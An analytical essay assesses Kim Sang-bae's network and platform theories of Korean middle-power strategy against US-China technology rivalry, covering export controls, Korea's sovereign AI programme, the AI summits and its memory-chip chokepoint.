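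Seoul had even less freedom to act where American law applied. From September 2020, Samsung and SK Hynix needed a US licence to sell Huawei any chips made with American technology. In October 2022, new US controls threatened the two companies' factories in China, which made about 40 per cent of Samsung's NAND flash memory and half of SK Hynix's DRAM. Seoul and the companies secured a one-year exemption and then, in October 2023, an open-ended one. These exemptions were valuable, but Korea had won them by bargaining with an ally for its own firms. In August 2025, Washington announced that it would withdraw the open-ended exemption.

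Kim concludes that Korea's participation in both American and Chinese platforms is an advantage while the two countries are on good terms, but becomes a dilemma as the gap between them widens. He expected the next choice to be harder than the one over Huawei and wanted Seoul to decide what it could contribute as a middle power before the pressure came. Segal, writing from the American side, also thinks Korea depends too much on exports to China to fully join American efforts to cut technological ties.

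### From networks to platforms

By December 2022 Kim was writing about "economic security and technology alliances" for *Trade & Security*, a journal of KOSTI, the agency that administers Korea's controls on strategic goods. A year later he revised his framework in an article for the journal *National Strategy* and in a shorter essay, *The Rise of the Platform State* (2023).

In the shorter version, Kim writes that Korea's middle-power strategy of the previous decade assumed a cooperative, globalising world in which the country could look for niches and partners. He now sees a more hostile and inward-looking contest, closer to a zero-sum game, and argues that "platform" describes it better than "network". A platform's members are tightly bound to one another, but it is doubtful how open the platform is to outsiders or how compatible it is with their systems. "Inter-platform politics" therefore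 replaces inter-network politics. This is a substantial concession, because a broker needs outsiders to be able to connect.

*Platform power* comes from designing the rules by which others interact. A platform becomes more valuable to its users as more people join, which makes it harder to leave. A company in Silicon Valley or Shenzhen can censor a keyword or ban a group of users around the world, and other governments may have little say in the decision.

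The *platform state* is a state and its large platform firms acting together in geopolitical competition. Kim objects to the usual picture of governments regulating and companies resisting. He draws on Steve Rolf and Seth Schindler, who in 2022 described "state platform capitalism" in the United States and China. Since the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, states have intervened more directly in their economies, as investors and producers as well as regulators, and they use platform firms for national ends. The firms cooperate to gain support abroad and privileged access to data and markets at home, and to avoid punitive regulation.

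In the United States, fairly loose regulation allows big platforms to combine with venture capital and private finance, and the government increasingly backs them overseas. China regulates its platforms strictly at home and helps them expand abroad with state finance and public–private partnerships. Seungjoo Lee, Kim's co-editor, similarly describes platform rivalry as competition among firms and among states at once, in which governments try to shape a world order that suits their own companies.

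*Platform geopolitics* results from competition between platform states, which restrict data flows, issue digital currencies and regulate social media. Each wants to draw other countries' territory into its sphere through infrastructure and economic integration, not to become self-sufficient. Kim extends the idea beyond technology companies to China's Belt and Road programme and the American Indo-Pacific strategy. He describes the American strategy as a platform on which allies develop political, security and technological "applications". Korea's Indo-Pacific strategy of December 2022 would count as one of these, although Ishida finds that it concentrates on non-traditional security.

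Kim argues persuasively that the US and Chinese technology camps were separating. Huawei's HarmonyOS could run Android apps in 2019, but Huawei dropped that compatibility in a new version in 2024. Kim is less convincing on how far the camps had already separated. His own pandemic-era essay reports that about half of Apple's App Store sales came from China, and that Alibaba's payment business had invested in Korea's Kakao Pay.

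Governments did not divide neatly into American and Chinese camps either. By the end of August 2020, the United States counted more than 30 countries in the Clean Network. China proposed a rival Global Initiative on Data Security that September. According to Segal, the Arab League and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation supported it, while the Association of Southeast Asian Nations was noncommittal. Korea formally joined neither scheme. Kim's term also makes American firms and their government look more united than they often are, since Washington has brought competition cases against several of the platforms that are supposed to be its partners.

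### A broker between platforms

In principle, incompatibility should make a broker more valuable. A platform with n users allows n(n − 1)/2 pairs to interact, or 45 pairs for ten users. If the ten users split evenly between two incompatible platforms, each platform allows only ten pairs, and 25 of the original 45 are lost. A broker that could connect the two platforms would restore all 25.

Two parties in a network can form a tie if both want one, but a platform's owner controls the interface and can close it to a go-between. The go-between may also lose its role by succeeding. In the 1890s, engineers used rotary converters to link direct-current and alternating-current electricity systems. Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn argued in 1988 that these converters helped alternating current win, because companies could adopt it without scrapping their old equipment. A country that connects two platforms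 might likewise help its partners move to the stronger one.

The Huawei dispute raises a different problem, because the equipment was technically compatible. Huawei, Ericsson and Samsung all build to the same international 5G standard, and the same phones work on all their networks. The conflict was political, and making systems compatible does nothing for a buyer who distrusts the supplier. Korea might have offered independent testing that both sides accepted, but Washington objected to the Chinese state's hold over the company, which no test could have removed.

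Standards bodies still give Korea some room to act because Chinese and American companies both need them. A Korean candidate, Cho Sung-hwan, defeated a Chinese one in the 2022 election for president of the International Organization for Standardization. The president can influence procedure but cannot impose a standard. Segal recommends that Korea work in these bodies alongside the United States, which would make Korea a coalition partner rather than a go-between.

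### A platform of Korea's own

In 2023, Kim called for more serious thought about platform power as a strategy and the platform state as a model. He complained that the Korean government and Korean companies were looking only at the domestic market and missing the global contest. He shifted the emphasis of his earlier strategy without withdrawing it. In that strategy, Korea's network position was meant to compensate for its lack of size, but platforms need size more than almost any other business.

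In the 2024 slides, Kim points to Korea's own search engine, social media, data centres and semiconductor industry as strengths it can build on. He also calls Korea the only country with its own alternative to Microsoft's word processor, which is an exaggeration, since Japan has Ichitaro and China has WPS. He accepts that a domestic platform alone will not be enough.

Dongwoo Kim is more hopeful in *South Korea as a Fourth Industrial Revolution Middle Power?* (2021). He argues that technological change has created new openings for middle powers, and that technology, networks and governance could let them act. Of these three factors, only networks correspond to position in Kim Sang-bae's sense, so even his argument depends partly on what Korea owns.

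A government can also build a platform at home without challenging Google or Alibaba. *From Developmental State to Platform State*, a research note in the journal *Asia Pacific Viewpoint*, finds that Korea is becoming a "platform state", meaning a state that itself provides digital infrastructure, data and standards. A domestic platform is a more modest goal than Kim's and better suited to Korea's size, but it gives Seoul no power over users in other countries.

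Naver came closest of any Korean company to having such a hold. Its messaging service Line became the most popular in Japan, and in 2021 Naver and the Japanese company SoftBank put Line under a joint holding company. After a leak of users' data in 2023, the Japanese government told Line's operator to review its capital relationship with Naver, which many Koreans took as an attempt to push Naver out. Japan and Korea belong to the same camp on Kim's map because both are American allies, but a Korean platform can evidently arouse a government's suspicion even within that camp.

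## Kim's AI strategy and its test, 2024 to 2026

Kim gave his advice on AI in a lecture to a software-industry conference on 3 December 2024. He presented it as a digital strategy for a "Global Pivotal State", President Yoon Suk Yeol's slogan. Yoon declared martial law that night and lost office four months later.

In the lecture, Kim divides AI rivalry into three dimensions. The first is technology, which includes chips, models, skilled people and the platforms built on them. The second is norms, where governments compete over regulation and over which dangers count as security issues. The third is arms, in which Kim includes alliance diplomacy and export controls as well as weapons.

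Kim ranks Korea sixth in the world in AI technology and in the top ten for talent, but notes that Koreans use AI little and that many specialists leave. He lists the government's plans of September 2024, which included a fifteenfold increase in advanced AI processors and 65 trillion won of private investment between 2024 and 2027. Kim wants Korea to have its own models and data, but warns that AI is a "game of scale" in which domestic capacity is not enough. Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026), in *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants*, put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's computing power at over 90 per cent.

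Diplomacy therefore has to add three roles, which closely follow the strategies Kim proposed for cyber security in 2014:

- **Brokerage** between closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Google, and open ones, such as those of Meta and Alibaba, which anyone can download and adapt. Korean companies would look for openings between the two and build a platform for applied AI.
- **Coalitions** between advanced and developing countries, around sovereign AI (models, data and computing that a country controls itself) and models for smaller languages.
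- **Norms** between Western and non-Western positions. Kim suggests a balance of regulation and innovation, help for countries that lack AI, and a vision of "AI peace" that goes beyond AI security.

Kim has since written the first chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of International Politics* (October 2025). Its publisher describes Korea's decisions as whether to lead or seek a niche, whether to join closed or open ecosystems, and what part to play in making norms. Kim's strategy now includes self-strengthening as well as networks. In a 2026 article with Shin Seung-hyu, he defines "digital statecraft" as reading the times, strengthening oneself and making use of networks.

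### The sovereign AI programme

In July 2025 the Korean government began a project to develop Korean AI models, with five teams competing. It wants one or two models that reach about 95 per cent of the leading models' performance by 2027, according to Novasia, a magazine at Yonsei University. Entrants must design and train their models in Korea from scratch. Early in 2026 the government eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI, kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, and added Motif Technologies. The winner is due to receive more than 200 billion won (roughly 140 million dollars) of public money. Separately, Nvidia promised in October 2025 to supply Korea with 260,000 advanced processors by 2030.

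Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, questions the project in the Herald Business. She argues that a model that matches the leading ones in 2027 will soon fall behind without further spending. She would rather fund small models specialised in Korean language and law, more efficient computing, and better methods of testing AI.

Naver lost its place because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. The rule makes sense if the aim is independence, but it fits badly with the brokerage role Kim proposes for Korea, since a Korean company working between ecosystems will want to combine parts from several of them.

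In the lecture Kim asked what an "AI incident" on the scale of the Huawei dispute would do to Korea. One came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Korea Internet & Security Agency and several Korean chip and telecom companies lost access overnight (Kim Kyung-jin 2026, *AI Sovereignty Cannot Be Defended with Scattered GPUs*). The controls lasted 18 days. Kim Sang-bae had listed export controls on language models as an American measure against China, but these controls affected Korea, a US ally.

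Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon used the episode to argue that a country without its own AI ends up depending on someone else's, Shim Ji-hye (2026) reported for the news agency Newsis. The episode supports the self-strengthening half of Kim's advice better than the diplomatic half. Korea could not have kept the models running by positioning itself between other countries, although a Korean model some way behind the best would have been only a partial substitute.

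### Between closed and open models

Kim made a good choice in having Korea bridge the gap between open and closed AI models. In 2024 both Meta and Alibaba were on the open side, so this divide did not match the one between the United States and China. Korea could work with both open and closed developers without seeming to leave the American camp.

The two lines have since moved closer together. Hickok cites figures from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, showing that Chinese models made up 17.1 per cent of downloads in a year and overtook American ones for the first time. Early in 2026 she cited an expert estimate that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, with the gap expected to narrow. A Korean company that wants a strong open model is now likely to use a Chinese one.

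A gap in performance remains, but it is hardly a structural hole for Korea to bridge, because developers in Brazil or California can download Qwen without help from Seoul. They may not trust it, though, and Korea could offer independent testing of Chinese models. This would be useful, but Korea would have to compete for the role with every other country that has a competent laboratory.

Washington also limits what Korea can do. At a Korea Times roundtable in October 2026, Kim Sung-han, Yoon's former national security adviser, said that Korea could cooperate with China on AI, except for its most advanced and military uses, but should first consult the White House about the limits. Lee Jun-seok, an opposition member of parliament, warned against shutting China out, because Chinese models are much cheaper to run (Nam Hyun-woo (2026), in *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic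 clarity*). Kim Sung-han's advice is prudent for an ally, but a go-between that clears its dealings with Washington in advance will look to Beijing like an American representative.

Korea did better as host of the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, which both Donald Trump and Xi Jinping came to. Chatham House notes that President Lee Jae-myung's government had made AI one of the summit's themes. The leaders adopted an APEC AI Initiative, a voluntary text that both powers accepted. This is the best evidence for a Korean brokerage role in AI, though a voluntary text requires little of either power. At their own summit in September 2026, Washington and Beijing set up a direct channel for dealing with AI accidents, the kind of link that reduces the broker's score to zero in the betweenness example.

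### Partners rich and poor

Korea has joint AI projects, but they are small, and the best documented are with other rich countries. In July 2026 its national AI research hub held a workshop in Seoul with Japan's RIKEN and Canada's Vector Institute. A ZDNet Korea column describes the workshop as the start of a research partnership. The Korean university KAIST had already worked with institutes in Canada, Britain, Germany and France on *A Blueprint for Multinational Development* (2025), a study of a joint body for advanced AI research. The study calls such countries "bridge powers". Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, warns in KAIST's announcement (2026) that these countries will soon face barriers too high to overcome alone. The study proposes that they pool resources. This is coalition diplomacy, but Kim had in mind coalitions between advanced and developing countries.

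Korea's outreach to developing countries has produced more visits than projects. Chanlett-Avery and Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, think that Korea could link the Global South and North, partly because it rose from poverty. They point to President Lee's trips to Brazil, India, Vietnam and the Philippines in 2026. Kim Yongjune (2026), in *South Korea Positions Itself as a Global Third Force*, likewise describes a role Korea could play, staying out of the head-to-head contest and defending every nation's right to govern its own AI. Pearls and Irritations' *South Korea's middle power diplomacy faces a harder test* calls Korea's efforts to build middle-power coalitions "tentative".

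China is competing for the same partners. Yoo Ja-in (2026) reports for HuffPost Korea that it offers developing countries an AI-based early-warning system and open models that cost less than American ones. Korea's counter-offer would be models for smaller languages, but Hickok doubts that a Korean model would suit foreign users, who could complain of its Korean bias just as Koreans complain of American and Chinese bias. Sovereign AI is also an awkward cause for a coalition, because a government that wants control of its own AI has little reason to replace an American supplier with a Korean one, unless Korea teaches it how to build and test models and then lets that government control them.

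Two statements in late 2026 might have shown which countries Korea could bring together, but Korea's participation in either is unconfirmed, so they cannot be used as evidence for Kim's strategy. The leaders of 21 middle powers issued the first on 22 September, and the Paris declaration followed on 9 November. The United States and China joined neither.

### What the Seoul meetings left behind

The norm-setting role in Kim's strategy has the longest record, much of it from before his lecture. In May 2024 Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series that Britain had started. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung, Naver and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks defining intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Governments also agreed to connect their AI safety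 institutes, and Korea opened its own that November.

Leading laboratories still release models under the frameworks. Korea can claim only part of the credit, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023. The summit turned a practice of a few American companies into a promise that Korean and Chinese companies also made, which is close to what Kim means by a norm between camps.

In September 2024 Seoul hosted a summit on military AI, where 61 countries adopted a non-binding Blueprint for Action, as former foreign minister Park Jin (2026) recalls. China attended but did not endorse it. The Netherlands and Korea then took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which passed their resolution that December. This was a better result than Korea's cyber conferences achieved. Support was weaker at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries attending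 signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

Korea also passed the world's second general AI law, after the European Union's, and it took effect in January 2026. Such a law contributes to norm diplomacy if other countries borrow from it. According to the chapter on regulation in the book that Kim opens, however, Korea lacks the scale to lead by itself and should build up its voice within an existing forum, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. That would place Korea inside the Western camp rather than between the camps.

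### Strong in supply, weak on pace

On 23 November 2026 the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a think tank linked to Korea's intelligence service, published a report on proposals to slow frontier AI until evaluation and control catch up. Park Kwang-ha (2026), in *INSS: Korea Lacks Influence over the Pacing of AI*, writes that the report found Korea to be strong in the AI supply chain but to have little say over how fast the most advanced models arrive. Korea makes much of the memory in AI servers and leads the American import market for large transformers, and its three main makers of power equipment had orders worth over 32 trillion won in early 2026.

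The institute traces this weakness to evaluation. Korea's AI Safety Institute has tested 42 models, none of them before release. A government that sees a model only after release can describe the risks, but it cannot ask for changes or a delay while these are still easy to make.

Britain's experience suggests that skill would not solve the problem. Its AI Security Institute is among the most experienced evaluators in the world, yet it did not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release. The White House cyber office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the British institute new models until the US government had finished its own review. Access depends on Washington, which can cut it off even for one of its closest allies.

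INSS recommends that Korea aim for "conditional influence", which means using its supply chain and its help with evaluation to affect how others carry out an agreement, even though it could not veto the agreement or set the pace of AI. To gain this influence, INSS wants Korea to write its own criteria for each level of risk, assess cyber threats jointly with the United States, and work with the EU and other countries that control bottlenecks. Seoul speaks of "speed responsibility" but has not yet defined those criteria. INSS's proposal resembles Kim's norm role but adds material leverage.

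### Other strategies for Korea

The main alternatives to Kim's strategy are based on what Korea makes. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers middle powers four options: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Kim's coalitions are a form of sharing sovereignty and his brokerage resembles hedging, while most of his rivals prefer specialisation or alignment.

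Draudt-Véjares and Kim's co-editor, Seungjoo Lee, describe alignment with Washington as a way to gain leverage, not as an endpoint. In their account, the government builds AI capacity at home while companies make themselves hard to replace in the American system. Samsung and SK Hynix sell memory to Nvidia, for example, and Hyundai plans to make robots in Georgia. They warn that Korea could become trapped in American systems, or be left without a reliable partner if the United States pulls back. The June controls briefly exposed Korea to the first danger. Neither its alliance with Washington nor its memory chips won it an exemption.

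Kim Sung-han would tie Korea more closely to the United States. In *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, written for CSIS in July 2026, he argues that the United States invents well but has lost much of its manufacturing, and that Korea can turn American inventions into factories, robots and weapons. He proposes a permanent dialogue on AI, energy and semiconductors, led by the White House and the Korean presidential office. He too uses the metaphor of a bridge, but applies it to connecting American software with Korean industry. He also calls for the two allies to lead on "democratic AI standards", which would make it harder for Korea to mediate between Western and non-Western norms.

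Speakers at the Korea Times roundtable wanted Korea to be indispensable to both powers, but their concrete ideas mostly served the United States (Nam, in *Korea's blueprint*). Lee Do-kyung, who runs the company Bone AI, proposed a "forward-deployed industrial base" that would build and repair drones for American and allied forces, since a spare motor can take three to four months to arrive from the United States by sea. Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cyber security, suggested recording the skills of experienced shipyard welders as data for training robots. Lim's idea is the more original, because the data would be hard to copy and would not commit Korea to either side.

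Kong (2026), in *Between Giants*, is closer to Kim's position. He recommends strategic autonomy, meaning adjusting the alliance, guarding against Chinese coercion and finding more partners. Autonomy reduces what other countries can do to Korea, but it does not by itself give Korea influence over them, which Kim promises and which is harder to achieve.

### Are chips a position?

If Korea's influence in AI comes from memory chips, Kim's theory seems to leave out the source of that influence. Chipmaking depends on resources such as factories, patents and engineers, which have little part in Kim's three roles.

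A defender of Kim could reply that a chokepoint in a supply chain is itself a position in a network. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that states with authority over the hubs of global networks can cut others off. AI hardware has several such hubs. Lee Nae-chan's *Our Governance Strategy amid the Contest for AI Hegemony* (2026) lists Dutch lithography machines, Japanese equipment and materials, Taiwanese chip-making and Korean memory as technologies that the United States needs from its allies.

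Simple arithmetic supports the reply. Samsung and SK Hynix control roughly 90 per cent of the supply of high bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. If other makers could raise their output by half in an emergency, a halt in Korean deliveries would leave buyers with 15 per cent of normal supply (0.10 × 1.5). If competitors first grew until Korea's unchanged output was only 60 per cent of a larger market, the same halt would leave buyers with 60 per cent (0.40 × 1.5). Korea would have the same factories but much less power to disrupt supply. This change is plausible, since Micron in the United States and several Chinese companies are expanding in advanced memory. Kim Sung-han told the roundtable that Korea relies too heavily on this one product and should move into advanced packaging, the technology for joining chips together.

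The reply succeeds, but it changes the theory, because a chokepoint gives a country the power to withhold what others need rather than a broker's power to connect parties who lack a good link. A chokepoint also takes decades of investment to build, so it cannot make up for a lack of resources as Kim originally hoped network position would.

Seoul's control over the chokepoint is also incomplete. Korean memory-makers depend on American technology, as the Huawei controls of 2020 showed, and on their customers. If Korea cut deliveries to gain a say over frontier AI, it would damage its own exports and the ally that defends it. INSS's proposal to work with other countries that hold chokepoints would spread that risk. But it would require the Netherlands, Japan or Taiwan to pressure the United States in support of a common position on AI, and all three also rely on American protection.
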